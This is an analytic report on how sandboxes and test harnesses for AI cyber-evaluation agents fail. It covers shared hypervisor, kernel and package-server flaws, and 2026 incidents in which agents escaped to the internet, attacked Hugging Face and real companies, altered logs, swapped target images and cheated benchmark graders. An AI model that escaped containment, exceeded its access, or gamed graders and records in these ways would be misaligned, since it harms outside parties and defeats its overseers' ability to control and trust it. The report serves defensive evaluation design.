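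The most recent comparison, *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026), tested five sandbox products for AI agents on one server and counted the different system calls each product's isolation software made to the host during the heavier of two workloads. Cloud Hypervisor made 8, Firecracker 13, libkrun (another small monitor) 25, gVisor 41 and runc 62. The virtual machines have a clear advantage by this measure. The lists of permitted calls had grown since 2020, from 36 to 55 for Firecracker and from 53 to 84 for gVisor, though the two studies may not have used the same settings.

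The studies disagree about Firecracker at least partly because they used different measures. One counted lines of code, one functions and one system calls, and none counted escapes. Rashidi reviewed 39 papers on the security of AI coding agents and found that researchers almost never compare isolation designs on a shared benchmark. Published data do not yet show how much less often an agent would escape from Firecracker than from gVisor.

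The 2026 study's more useful findings concern products built on these technologies. Daytona started its Docker containers in a privileged mode that disabled Docker's default system-call filter, and operators could not restore the filter without changing Daytona's source code. The product built on libkrun also had no system-call filter around its monitor. Andronchik and Lokhmakov also found that the self-hosted version of E2B, which uses Firecracker, had kept the same default Firecracker version for 399 days. Arrakis had last changed its Cloud Hypervisor version in February 2025. Although E2B and Arrakis use different monitors, both could miss security fixes because nobody had updated the version number.

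libkrun had no published vulnerabilities at all. It also had no continuous automated testing by its developers and no academic study behind it, so Andronchik and Lokhmakov treat the empty record as a lack of information and leave libkrun out of that ranking.

### Flaws that affected several products at once

In 2015, Jason Geffner of the security company CrowdStrike found a flaw called VENOM in QEMU's virtual floppy disk controller. Red Hat's *VENOM* says both the KVM/QEMU and Xen hypervisors used this component. The flaw allowed an administrator inside the guest to crash the guest and possibly run code outside it. According to CIRCL's *TR-37*, an advisory from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, VENOM also affected Oracle's VirtualBox but not Hyper-V, VMware or the emulator Bochs.

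An operator who used both KVM and Xen for diversity would have had the same flaw in both hypervisors. VMware or Hyper-V would have helped because their device code was different. The vulnerable code was present even where floppy emulation was unavailable, and CIRCL warns that attackers could still trigger the flaw there. Firecracker's designers later avoided this sort of problem by leaving out most devices.

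Januscape, which became public in July 2026, was a flaw in KVM itself. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) dates it to 2010 and says it affected both Intel and AMD hosts. An attacker could break out of a virtual machine or crash the host's kernel. The University of Michigan's *Januscape Linux flaw*, a notice to its computing staff, adds that an attacker could take over every other virtual machine on the host. VENOM had affected both KVM and Xen because both used QEMU. Januscape could not affect Xen, but replacing QEMU with another monitor would not have removed it from a KVM host.

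To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed administrator rights in the guest and a host that allowed nested virtualization, which means running one virtual machine inside another. Ubuntu's *Januscape Linux vulnerability mitigations available* advised operators to disable nested virtualization until they could install a fixed kernel. This is harder for cyber evaluators than for most operators because a kernel target usually runs in its own virtual machine. An evaluator who rents a cloud machine and wants KVM's speed therefore has to run the target's machine inside the rented one.

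Operators could also depend on someone else for the fix. Linux's developers released it on 4 July, two days before the flaw became public, but Cozystack warned that every current version of Talos Linux, a system for running clusters, still had a vulnerable kernel. An operator with several separate Talos clusters would have had to wait for a fixed version before patching any of them.

Virtual machines and containers can share networking code even when they have no monitor in common. QEMU's *libslirp* page describes the library as one "used by virtual machines, containers or various tools". Containers can use libslirp through a program called slirp4netns, and the slirp4netns project lists Docker and Podman among the projects that can use the program. According to Rootless Containers' *Outgoing connections*, Docker uses slirp4netns by default when running without administrator rights, if it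 is installed. Docker normally uses the host kernel's networking instead.

Ubuntu's *USN-8550-1* (July 2026) reported a flaw in libslirp that might let an administrator inside a virtual machine read the host process's memory. Ubuntu describes the risk only for virtual machines, and it is unclear whether a container could have triggered the flaw. But an evaluator who responded by moving an agent from QEMU to a rootless container might still have been using libslirp.

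Podman 5.0 switched from slirp4netns to a newer program called pasta. Red Hat notes that pasta is the same program as passt, which does the equivalent job for virtual machines. The switch got rid of the old library's flaws, but containers and virtual machines now share a different component.

### Flaws in the processor

Layers with no software in common still share a processor if they run on the same machine. To save time, processors predict which instructions will come next and start on them early. When a prediction is wrong, the processor discards the result, but traces remain in its fast internal memory, and another program can sometimes work out secret data from them. These flaws usually leak information rather than give an attacker control. In an evaluation, they could leak a password or flag, which an agent might then use to get further.

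Meltdown, which became public in January 2018, let ordinary programs read kernel memory on most Intel processors of the time. Containers were exposed because they share the host's kernel. A fully virtualized machine had its own kernel, and a program inside it could read only that kernel's memory, so virtual machines were the better barrier against Meltdown. L1TF, which became public that August, removed this advantage on many Intel processors by letting a virtual machine read data that the host or another virtual machine had left in the processor's cache.

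The problem persisted after the updates for these two flaws and on newer hardware. In September 2025 researchers at ETH Zurich described VMScape, an attack that let a guest on KVM read memory from the QEMU process on the host. It worked on several generations of AMD processors and on some older Intel ones. Linux's developers added a protection, but such protections can slow a machine down, and some administrators turn them off.

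Some processor leaks are much weaker than this. *Dynamic Frequency-Based Fingerprinting Attacks against Modern Sandbox Environments* (2024) examines how changes in the processor's speed can reveal what kind of program is running. It covers Docker, gVisor and Firecracker, three sandboxes with quite different software on the same kind of chip. Identifying a program is far from escaping a sandbox, but it shows that a sandbox can hide files and memory and still leak some information. Andronchik and Lokhmakov excluded processor leaks from their comparison, so a product's good marks there are not evidence that it resists such leaks.

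### An AI agent against QEMU and Firecracker

In August 2026 the security company Trail of Bits tested an agent against two of these technologies. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* describes how one of the company's engineers asked OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a QEMU/KVM virtual machine and read a flag on the host. The host was the engineer's own development computer, running Debian 12, an older version of Linux that still received security updates.

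The test went through three rounds, with the engineer updating the host after each of the first two:

1. The agent found that the host was vulnerable to Januscape and wrote an exploit for it. The attempt crashed the host.
2. After a kernel update, the agent escaped through libslirp. One of the two flaws it used was publicly known and the other had a fix that nobody had labelled as a security fix. Debian 12's version of the library had neither fix.
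3. The engineer then built the newest QEMU and libslirp from source, with only the features that the test needed. The agent worked for about twelve hours and escaped again with four flaws, one in QEMU, two in KVM and one in libslirp. Three of the four were zero-days.

Trail of Bits counts three escapes, but its description of the first round supports two escapes and a crash. The first round is also weaker evidence of the agent's skill than the others. Trail of Bits says no exploit for Januscape was public, but Cozystack says a working one was released with the disclosure.

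The parts that failed were the ones in the matrix. KVM, QEMU's device code and libslirp are separate projects, but the virtual machine's containment depended on all three being secure, and updating them did not make them independent barriers. The agent could not use one QEMU flaw it found, however, because the engineer had switched off the virtual display. When the agent tried to get through the host's print server, an access-control system called AppArmor blocked the files it needed. AppArmor worked because it was a different kind of protection from the one that had failed, although it too is part of the host's kernel.

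This was one test on one computer, with an unusual setup. The engineer had turned off the kernel's protections against processor flaws. The agent noticed this and tried to exploit it, but without reliable success. The agent also ran on the host and connected to the virtual machine from there, so it could learn things about the host that an agent confined to the virtual machine would have had to discover another way. The engineer accepted the risk of cheating because escape attempts were likely to crash the virtual machine and any final exploit could be checked afterwards.

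The same agent did not escape from Firecracker, but it crashed the host through Linux kernel flaws that the kernel's developers had already fixed but that remained on the machine. This roughly fits the matrix. Firecracker has neither QEMU's device code nor libslirp, two of the three components behind the earlier escapes, but it still depends on the host's kernel. Trail of Bits considers it a much harder target and thinks the agent might have succeeded with more time. Even without an escape, a kernel crash stops every container and virtual machine on the host, along with any monitoring running there.

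## How did OpenAI's test agents get out of their containment in July 2026?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on ExploitGym reached the internet from an environment meant to keep them off it, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They got out through Artifactory, an internal server from which the test containers downloaded software packages. Attacking Artifactory was not part of any ExploitGym task, but a great many test runs depended on the server, and it had the internet connection that the agents lacked.

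Most of the public evidence about the containment comes from OpenAI. Two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's cooperation. However, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concentrates on 7 to 13 July and leaves out the agents' later takeover of OpenAI's own servers. The reviewers had not seen OpenAI's technical report before publication and did not check its claims. The security company CrowdStrike, working for OpenAI, helped validate the key findings. JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) confirms that the agents used previously unknown flaws in a copy of Artifactory that OpenAI hosted itself. OpenAI and JFrog, which makes Artifactory, both have an interest in how people see the incident.

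### The intended design

OpenAI gave each run its own container, with tools such as a command line, Python and a browser. It set network limits separately, depending on the workload. Some runs should have had no internet access. Others could read web pages through a central service called WebCache.

Agents often need to install software, and OpenAI didn't want every container to contact public package sites directly, so Artifactory fetched the packages, kept copies and passed them on. This reduced outside connections and made installation more reliable. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*, calls this kind of controlled package proxy a common pattern. ExploitGym had used a similar rule in its experiments.

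Many runs logged in to Artifactory with the same credential. The agents worked in separate sandboxes and the targets had their own containers, but METR points out that Artifactory does not isolate its users' activity. An agent could see which packages other agents were installing. By July, OpenAI was launching tens of thousands of agents in this environment.

This design put one service across two barriers, the one between the runs and the one to the internet.

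### From a missing file to control of the server

The trouble began in ordinary training runs, not in cyber evaluations. On 8 May, an agent had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive that it could not reach, so it attacked Artifactory to try to get them. The attack failed, but the agent wrote a file to the server along the way. Four days later, another agent left a note there asking other agents to upload a file it was missing. More agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board.

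The message board needed no software flaw. OpenAI had given the agents a shared login, and that login let them write to the server.

By the end of May, agents had used both of the services that gave them limited access to the outside, Artifactory and WebCache, to do more than OpenAI intended. On 26 May, agents exploited a flaw in Artifactory to send internet requests through it, relying partly on information from the message board. Other agents misused WebCache the same day. Their run had permission to use the web, but they exceeded it by using leaked logins to create material on Hugging Face, including a relay for further web requests. OpenAI has found no evidence that this was connected to the July intrusion.

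An internal team noticed the message board and some of the forbidden internet access around that time. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the incident in July did not recognize the significance of what the team had seen.

On 26 June, agents in an ExploitGym run used another unknown flaw to upgrade their ordinary access to administrator access, and over the following days they became able to run commands on the server. A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June after agents scanned the research network. Responders traced the scan to an ExploitGym evaluation and recognised that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and to reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff still advised that the evaluation did not have to stop.

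The monitor worked, but the protection failed at the human decision that followed. OpenAI has not published the reasons for that decision. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that the company missed or failed to act on several warning signs. OpenAI accepts that it should have responded earlier to some of them.

### Why rebuilding Artifactory did not restore the barrier

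Late on 4 July, the agents' heavy use made Artifactory unavailable. The next day, responders found that agents had created an administrator account and made other changes, and they took the server offline. A rebuilt copy was running early on 6 July. OpenAI had removed the shared login from new runs, blocked the known route to administrator rights and restricted the requests that agents could make. The rebuild also erased the message board. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

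Some of these measures worked. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the new copy failed on 6 July, and the agents did not regain administrator rights until 13 July. But just after midnight UTC on 8 July, less than 47 hours after the rebuilt server came online, agents without those rights used a different flaw in Artifactory to reach a public bug-tracking page.

That afternoon the agents also started a new message board, using folder names as messages. OpenAI says they could create folders without logging in, so removing the shared login had not stopped them from communicating. JFrog attributes the agents' shared memory to an upload credential that someone had left behind, which fits the May board better than the July one.

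Rebuilding a compromised server removes whatever an intruder left on it, but not the product's unreported flaws, which a fresh copy also contains. JFrog's security advisories give some idea of how many there were. The company published 43 Artifactory flaws between 27 July and 28 August 2026, while its list has only 20 earlier entries, going back to December 2021. At least six of the 43 could make the server send requests it should have refused, and JFrog published two of them on 25 August, seven weeks after the rebuild.

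Much of the jump probably came from how hard people and AI models were looking by then, and some of the flaws may not have affected OpenAI's copy. But blocking one flaw in such a product is poor evidence that no similar flaw remains. JFrog says OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event, but doesn't specify which event. If JFrog means the shutdown on 5 July, the agents got through a fully patched system.

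Containers with no internet access could still reach the new server, and it could still reach the internet, so OpenAI had narrowed that path without closing it. A second copy of the server would not have added a second barrier. The technical report mentions another Artifactory instance, on which agents were already exchanging messages by 17 June.

The agents also came to the test with practice at getting round part of its containment, because training and evaluation had relied on the same package service. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, says that the "highly persistent" model behind most of the July activity began training on 11 June, when the message board and the internet route both existed. OpenAI says the model's use of Artifactory for internet access developed during its training. Wiping the server did not affect what the model had learned.

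### Root access with no published cause

On 9 July, an agent working on an ExploitGym task gained root access (full administrator control) in the virtual machine that held its sandbox. A second agent did the same later that night, but OpenAI does not say how.

The public account doesn't give the cause of the access, so it's unclear whether shared code was at fault. A flaw in the virtual machine's Linux kernel could explain the access, and would be the closest parallel to ExploitGym's kernel tasks. A careless setting by an operator, like those in the easier scenarios of SandboxEscapeBench, could explain it equally well. The account gives no reason to prefer either explanation. It also doesn't report that either agent broke through the hypervisor beneath the virtual machine.

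OpenAI's outbound network controls blocked the second agent when it tried to connect to the internet directly that night. An agent with root access can usually switch off a filter inside its own virtual machine, so these controls presumably ran somewhere else. They stopped an agent that had already defeated its container, as an independent layer should. The agent then got out through Artifactory, the package server. The controls didn't prevent this because OpenAI had designed them to let runs reach the server, assuming that it would send out only the requests it was meant to send.

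Root access may not have been necessary, since other agents had reached the internet through Artifactory on 8 July, before the first reported root access.

OpenAI's description of the route has changed. In the first public account, on 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the agents exploited the package server and then moved between internal machines until they reached one with internet access. An update on 28 July mentioned only the flaw in the package server, Artifactory. The August report also describes Artifactory as the way out, and it treats the attacks on OpenAI's internal infrastructure as separate from the route to Hugging Face. OpenAI does not present this as a correction. If the first account is right, stronger barriers between internal machines might have prevented the escape, but in the August account the agents did not have to cross them.

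### The intrusion into Hugging Face and its detection

Once online, the agents inferred that Hugging Face might hold material related to their tasks. They were partly looking for information about how the benchmark would score them. Early on 11 July, they used leaked logins and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to obtain secrets from one of its production workers (the programs that process datasets). That afternoon, they used the same means to run their own commands on a worker. By 13 July they had run code on 41 of these workers, gained administrator-level access to a cluster of servers and copied four private code repositories. OpenAI says the agents went from one worker to several clusters in under 13 hours.

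Hugging Face was not part of OpenAI's containment, so its losses were a consequence of the escape rather than the failure of another layer. Hugging Face detected the intrusion before OpenAI did. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, described an attack, found earlier that week, by an autonomous AI agent system. OpenAI, not yet knowing that its agents were responsible, contacted Hugging Face the next day as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

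OpenAI's monitoring tool flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory accounts on 19 July. The company connected the activity with Hugging Face on 20 July, after finding stolen credentials that Hugging Face had already replaced.

OpenAI had another kind of monitor, which looks for signs of misbehaviour in a model's written reasoning, but it was not running on these evaluations. According to OpenAI, the version now in use would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI had used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitoring. The monitor does not rely on Artifactory to block anything, so the flaws that let the agents reach the internet would not by themselves have disabled it.

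### The Linux kernel flaw of 19 July

The agents regained control of Artifactory on 13 July through another flaw. Artifactory ran in containers, and on 19 July agents noticed that the host machine's Linux kernel had a recent, publicly known flaw. They adapted a public exploit for it, broke out of an Artifactory container and gained root access on the host. From there they could move through the connected environment.

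The agents' attack on the kernel that enforced a container is the clearest overlap in the incident between what ExploitGym tests and what contained the agents. The benchmark's kernel tasks ask agents to do roughly the same thing to a target. There is no sign that the flaw they used was among those tasks. OpenAI also doesn't say that these agents were working on kernel tasks, and the one flag it records from that afternoon came from an ordinary program rather than the kernel. Leaving kernel tasks out of the evaluation might therefore not have prevented the attack. A kernel without that flaw would have stopped this exploit, but OpenAI doesn't say whether a fix was available.

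The kernel flaw came too late to explain the escape to the internet. The technical report dates it to six days after the intrusion into Hugging Face and says that the attacks on OpenAI's infrastructure did not contribute to that intrusion. Willison's timeline, based on a talk OpenAI gave in early August, describes the flaw before the intrusion, so readers could easily mistake the flaw for a step towards it.

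The kernel flaw also doesn't explain everything that happened on 19 July. Agents had read 956 stored secrets 76 minutes before the first recorded root access on that machine. The secrets, all in one store, included keys for Artifactory, the package server, and credentials for the sensors of the OpenAI tool that monitored it. OpenAI does not report that the agents disabled the monitor, which had raised an alert more than two hours earlier. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after that alert.

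The agents also used stolen credentials to create public entry points into part of OpenAI's cloud network. A network boundary gives less protection when an intruder can get the credentials to change it.

### What each failure had in common with the others

The table sorts the failures by the three kinds of sharing: code, services, and assumptions or operators.

| Date | What failed | What was shared | Kind of sharing |
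|---|---|---|---|
| 12 May | Separation between runs | Artifactory and one login | Service |
| 26 May | Barrier to the internet | Artifactory's internet connection | Service; assumption about what it would fetch |
| 27 June | Response to the alert | Possibly the belief that the activity was still contained | Operators or assumption |
| 8 July | Rebuilt package server | The same product in the same position | Code and service |
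| 9 July | Container around the agent | No published cause | Unknown |
| 13 July | Administrator controls on the rebuilt server | The same product | Code and service |
| 19 July | Store of secrets | Keys for the package server and its monitoring | Service |
| 19 July | Container around Artifactory | Linux kernel, also the subject of 193 benchmark tasks | Code |

In May, the message board and the internet access used the same service, but the message board depended on permissions that OpenAI had granted and the internet access depended on a software flaw. By the stricter definitions of common-mode failure used in reliability engineering, these were separate failures, though the first helped to spread the second. The takeover on 26 June fits those definitions better, because one flaw gave agents control of a server that separated the runs from each other and from the internet.

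Artifactory supplied targets, although it was not one itself. It stored container images, the packaged files from which containers start, including one for a related benchmark, CyberGym. Beginning on 9 July, agents used a flaw in Artifactory to replace its stored copy of that image with their own. If a new target had started from the replacement, the agent could have controlled it without solving the task. OpenAI found no evidence that any run used the replacement. When a package server both contains agents and delivers their targets, a flaw in it can compromise an evaluation's results as well as its security.

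How the escape is classified affects which remedy to favour. A different kernel might have prevented the container breakout on 19 July, and perhaps the one on 9 July. It would not have closed the route to the internet on 8 July, which needed only a server that the network rules allowed agents to use. In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) calls the arrangement a classic failure of isolation, because every agent could reach one shared component with network access. OpenAI points out that it had tested the sandbox and that the agents combined several unknown flaws.

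Both points are right, but Horatau's is more useful to someone designing the next environment. The agents got through Artifactory by using unknown flaws, and the environment's design made that enough for them to escape. The earlier testing is also less reassuring than it sounds, because JFrog estimates that the whole chain of events took 3 million GPU-hours of computing, which few sandbox tests are likely to match.

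The attempts to get out also had a common cause: tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved. These made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents had shown the same pattern on a small scale in the May training runs, when they turned to Artifactory for lack of a file they needed. Many runs therefore tried to get out through the same server for the same reason, and a method that one agent discovered was soon available to others. A risk estimate that treats each run as an independent attempt would miss both effects.

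## What goes wrong when the test harness sits beside the agent?

A test harness can create the same problem as OpenAI's package server, where one flaw threatened both the containment and the results. The harness needs access to run the agent, manage the target and score the result, and an agent could use any of that access to cheat.

| Job | What the harness may share with the agent or target | Possible damage to the measurement | Possible damage to the containment |
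|---|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | Host machine, control interface, login for the AI model | The agent alters the record of its run | Control of the interface can mean control of the host |
| Managing the target | Control interface, image store | The agent chooses or changes the target | The agent gains a second machine, perhaps with wider access |
| Scoring | Machine, files, test programs | The agent reads the answers or alters the result | Often none, unless the scorer runs outside the container and executes what the agent supplies |

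Evaluators share these things mainly because it saves work. Running one machine costs less than running three, and a scorer often needs the software the agent has just installed.

The risk is greater in cyber evaluations because the agent is looking for weaknesses in software, and the harness is software. Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves*, argue that an agent may find it easier to break the test environment than to solve the task. If the target is a well-checked encryption library and the test runs on an average Linux system, the Linux system is probably weaker. They conclude that the environment must be more secure than the target.

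### A broken target in 2024

OpenAI (2024) described an early case in the system card for its o1 models. In a hacking challenge, o1-preview had to obtain a flag from a separate container, but the container failed to start. A misconfiguration had exposed Docker's control interface on the machine hosting the test, and the model found it by scanning the network. The model used the interface to find the broken container and briefly tried to repair it. It then started a new copy of the container with a command to print the flag, and read the flag in the log.

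Because the target was broken, the model had a reason to look around, and it got the flag through the open Docker interface. That access undermined both the measurement and the containment. The flag was genuine, so a scorer that checked only the flag would have recorded a success, even though the model had not exploited the intended weakness. Anyone who controls Docker on a machine can usually control the machine too, so the model had largely got past its own container, even if it used that access only to get the flag.

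OpenAI called the behaviour benign and compared it to ordinary troubleshooting. It said its infrastructure had remained secure and did not rely on the container or the virtual machine for security. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* (2025) describes the same events as reward hacking (earning a score without doing the task as intended) and says the model "had essentially escaped its testing environment", though on an isolated network. The accounts are compatible because OpenAI was describing the outer barriers, which held, and the paper was describing the inner one.

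### Answers, graders and images in OpenAI's 2026 report

OpenAI's technical report on the July incident includes cases from training as well as evaluations. In one training case, an agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not see. A flaw in the setup let the agent write files into the environment that held the original, and it used this to access and copy the library's code. The scorer rewarded the copy, so training reinforced the method.

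In another training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set one. The agent discovered that the browser supplied for the task had root privileges. It used them to gain root access and change the time, and it too received a reward.

Some models also tried to hide how they had obtained a flag. According to OpenAI, they tried to erase or alter their outputs and message logs, and to inject malicious code into the evaluator's container. The attempts OpenAI observed to manipulate the record of an agent's actions did not affect the logs that graders and monitors read. This is good evidence that the agents could not reach those logs, though a successful change would also have been the hardest to notice.

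OpenAI also had evidence from the models' written reasoning, which was highly explicit about these attempts, but evaluators can't count on having such evidence. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that models often cheated in AISI's cyber tests without mentioning it in their reasoning. When AISI asked them afterwards, they described the cheating as wrong less than half the time.

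An agent tried to change the target itself by substituting a CyberGym image in Artifactory, the package server. It used a zero-day to store its own image under the trusted one's name, so the harness could have started the substitute without detecting the change. OpenAI found no evidence that any workload fetched or ran the substitute.

This attempt resembles the o1 case. Both times, an agent tried to control the target through the system that starts it rather than through the weakness it was supposed to exploit. In 2024 the agent needed a misconfiguration, and in 2026 it found an unknown flaw. The 2026 case also undermines the usual remedy for a damaged target, which is to reset it. A reset depends on the image store, so if someone has tampered with the store, a reset can install a tampered image instead of a clean one.

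### Kimi K3 and the answer key

In August 2026, the US company Frontier Security tested Kimi K3, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a cyber benchmark built with AISI's Inspect software. *A GitHub Misconfiguration Let Kimi K3 Cheat a Cybersecurity Benchmark* (Paganini, 2026) summarises Frontier's report. The network rules blocked most sites, but the model found that it could reach GitHub, downloaded the benchmark's official repository and read the solutions.

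Frontier tested Kimi in a sandbox where a list of permitted sites, meant for package maintenance, left GitHub reachable. On 8 August, Frontier clarified that the sandbox had not provided unrestricted internet access, according to ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment, configuration and evidence*. An early report in The Star, *China's top AI model evaded testing environment, researchers say* (2026), had described the incident as an escape from an AISI sandbox, although Frontier, not AISI, had run the test. The report also said that Kimi had not tried to breach other companies' websites.

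ComplexDiscovery concludes that this was a failure of benchmark integrity and egress control, not an escape. That seems right, since the model went only where a rule allowed it to go. But eSecurity Planet's *Kimi K3 Reached GitHub During Cybersecurity Test, Exposing Sandbox Gap* reports that Frontier had expected the evaluation to prevent outside access. Someone had presumably thought of GitHub as a source of software and overlooked that it also held the answers. OpenAI's engineers made a similar assumption about Artifactory. Both openings existed so that agents could install packages.

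Yaron Singer, Frontier's chief executive, told Bloomberg that Kimi lacked guardrails that would have stopped the behaviour. The missing guardrails may explain why the model took the answers, but not why they were available. Frontier's researchers warned that other models with similar access could probably find the same shortcut, according to The Standard's *Chinese startup Moonshot's AI model breaks out of testing environment researchers say*.

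### Audits of benchmark scoring

In several audits in 2026, researchers looked for ways to earn points on benchmarks without doing the tasks. In April, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, scored 100% on six of eight benchmarks this way, about 98% on a seventh and 73% on the last (Buntz, 2026, *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks*). In a larger Berkeley audit in May, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026, *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*) built an auditing agent called BenchJack, which found 219 flaws in ten popular benchmarks. Its exploits achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them.

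The paper lists the main flaws behind each exploit. In six of the ten benchmarks, the scorer shared the agent's environment or trusted results that the agent could alter. In two, the agent could reach the answers, and in the other two, the scorer parsed or executed data that the agent controlled. None of the ten is mainly a test of hacking, so these counts are better evidence about how people build harnesses than about cyber evaluations in particular.

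Patching worked poorly where the design was at fault. After one round of patches, almost all the original exploits failed, but when Wang, Li and colleagues ran BenchJack again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Further rounds brought the share below 10% on those four. SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, two widely used tests of software work, remained highly exploitable. OpenAI had a similar problem with its rebuilt package server. Agents had narrower access than before but still escaped through a different flaw.

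A November study, Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues (2026), in *Who Grades the Agent?*, compared where common frameworks do their scoring:

| Framework or benchmark | Where it scores the agent's work |
|---|---|
| Inspect | The scorer runs on the host, but typically executes the agent's code in the sandbox where the agent worked |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | In the agent's own container |
| METR Task Standard | In the agent's own container, under a different user account |
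| SWE-Lancer | On the machine that the agent used |
| SWE-bench | In a fresh container with the agent's changes, but the verdict comes from a log those changes can influence |
| DeepSWE v1.1 | In a separate environment, after adding the agent's changes |

Houlamy and colleagues then converted 180 tasks from Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE to a design that keeps the expected answers and the verdict away from the agent's code. Of 429 attempts to tamper with the grading, the original graders accepted 230, or 54%, and the new design accepted none. AI agents had tailored these attacks to each task, so 54% is not an estimate of how often agents cheat. Separation didn't improve the tests. When an attacking agent could read the grading code, 42 of its 168 completed attempts still passed without solving the task, mostly because the original tests were too weak.

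Records of ordinary test runs show much lower rates. For *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman searched past logs from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They found successful cheating in at least 0.3% of logs on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, where models looked up flags and walkthroughs online. They also found it in at least 4.8% of logs on an internal benchmark of known vulnerabilities, where models crashed the target server instead of exploiting the intended flaw and the scorer accepted the crash. Better isolation would not have stopped models from passing by crashing the server, because the scoring rule was wrong.

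Cyber evaluations that use flags avoid the most common fault in these audits. A scorer can compare a submitted flag with the correct one without running any of the agent's code, so the main thing to protect is the flag. But ExploitGym's AI judge also reads a record full of text from the agent under test. OpenAI's models tried to exploit automated graders by printing outputs designed to mislead them.

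Poor separation between the agent and the harness can invalidate a whole experiment. *DreamBench-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of memory in software agents, discarded its first run after an audit because the agents had not been properly isolated. Later runs used containers without access to the harness or the reference solutions. The containers still had a network connection, which the agent needed to call its model, so the benchmark's documentation does not claim network isolation.

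Few researchers test the harness itself for such weaknesses. SandboxEval, one exception in Rashidi's survey, checks an evaluation framework for data leaks, unauthorised file changes and unwanted network access.

### When a wrong score leads to an escape

A score is wrong if it doesn't measure the skill the evaluator meant to test. This can happen while the agent stays inside its container. On SWE-bench, for example, an agent could include a file in its solution that changed the reported result of every test. Houlamy and colleagues point out that a stronger sandbox wouldn't stop this attack, because the benchmark itself grants the access the attack needs. Conversely, an agent could solve its task honestly and then escape, and the score would still be right.

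Cheating leads to an escape when what the agent needs lies beyond a barrier. OpenAI's agents went to Hugging Face because they thought it might hold solutions. In a smaller case at AISI, a configuration mistake had made a cyber task impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation infrastructure, and set off a security alert. AISI says the attempt did no damage but could have succeeded against a less secure design.

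Moving the answers out of the agent's container removes the easy ways to cheat, but an agent that still tries to cheat then has more to gain from attacking the container. Evaluators should move the answers anyway, because they can't trust the scores otherwise.

A scoring error during training can contribute to an escape attempt in a later evaluation, even if the two environments share no software. When a scorer rewards an answer that the agent obtained by probing its surroundings, the model learns to probe. OpenAI found that this probing became more frequent during one of the training runs for the model that drove most of the July activity.

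An escape can also produce a wrong score. If the agent, target and scorer run in containers on one host, an agent that takes over the host can read the flag or change the verdict. Houlamy and colleagues acknowledge that a kernel exploit would defeat every boundary in their design when it runs on Docker.

The o1 case, the AISI case and several OpenAI cases began with a task the agent could not complete as intended, because the target was down, a file was missing or the interface lacked a function. Evaluators can't confirm that every hard task has a solution, and some ExploitGym tasks have no known working exploit. But evaluators can check that the target is running before they start the agent, and stop the run if the target goes down.

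## Can protections fail together when they share no code?

In 2026, Claude models broke into the systems of several real organisations during hacking tests that should have had no internet connection. A misconfiguration had left the connection open, so the models could get online without defeating the containment. Neither Anthropic, which makes Claude, nor Irregular, the security company that built the tests, knew about the misconfiguration. Several protections then failed together. They shared no code, but they all depended on the belief that the test environment was sealed.

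### Four incidents at one evaluator

After OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had escaped, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents across six runs, all in Irregular's environments. In each of the six, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a flag. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access. This was untrue because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between it and Irregular.

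The most damaging incident began when Irregular gave a fictional target a name that happened to match a real domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, found the real one on the internet and broke into it instead. It extracted credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of production data.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software. The package targeted the fictional company's computers, but 15 real systems installed it before PyPI removed it about an hour after publication. Anthropic believes all 15 belonged to security vendors that scan new packages. One vendor's scanner leaked credentials, which the model used to enter the vendor's live database.

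An unreleased research model caused the remaining incident. The environment automatically shut down the target machine after 24 hours, while the model was still working on it. The model then scanned roughly 9,000 alternative targets and broke into an unrelated company's systems. Anthropic later replayed the moment when the model discovered the target was gone, this time giving it a command for abandoning a broken task. In every replay, the model used the command within four turns.

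In August Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The first review had missed a group of transcripts from runs that also turned out to have internet access. According to its September alignment assessment, Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for traces of internet use, such as public addresses. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million transcripts flagged by the search and found no further cases of similar severity. This wider search relied less on knowing in advance which tests had internet access, which Anthropic had got wrong before.

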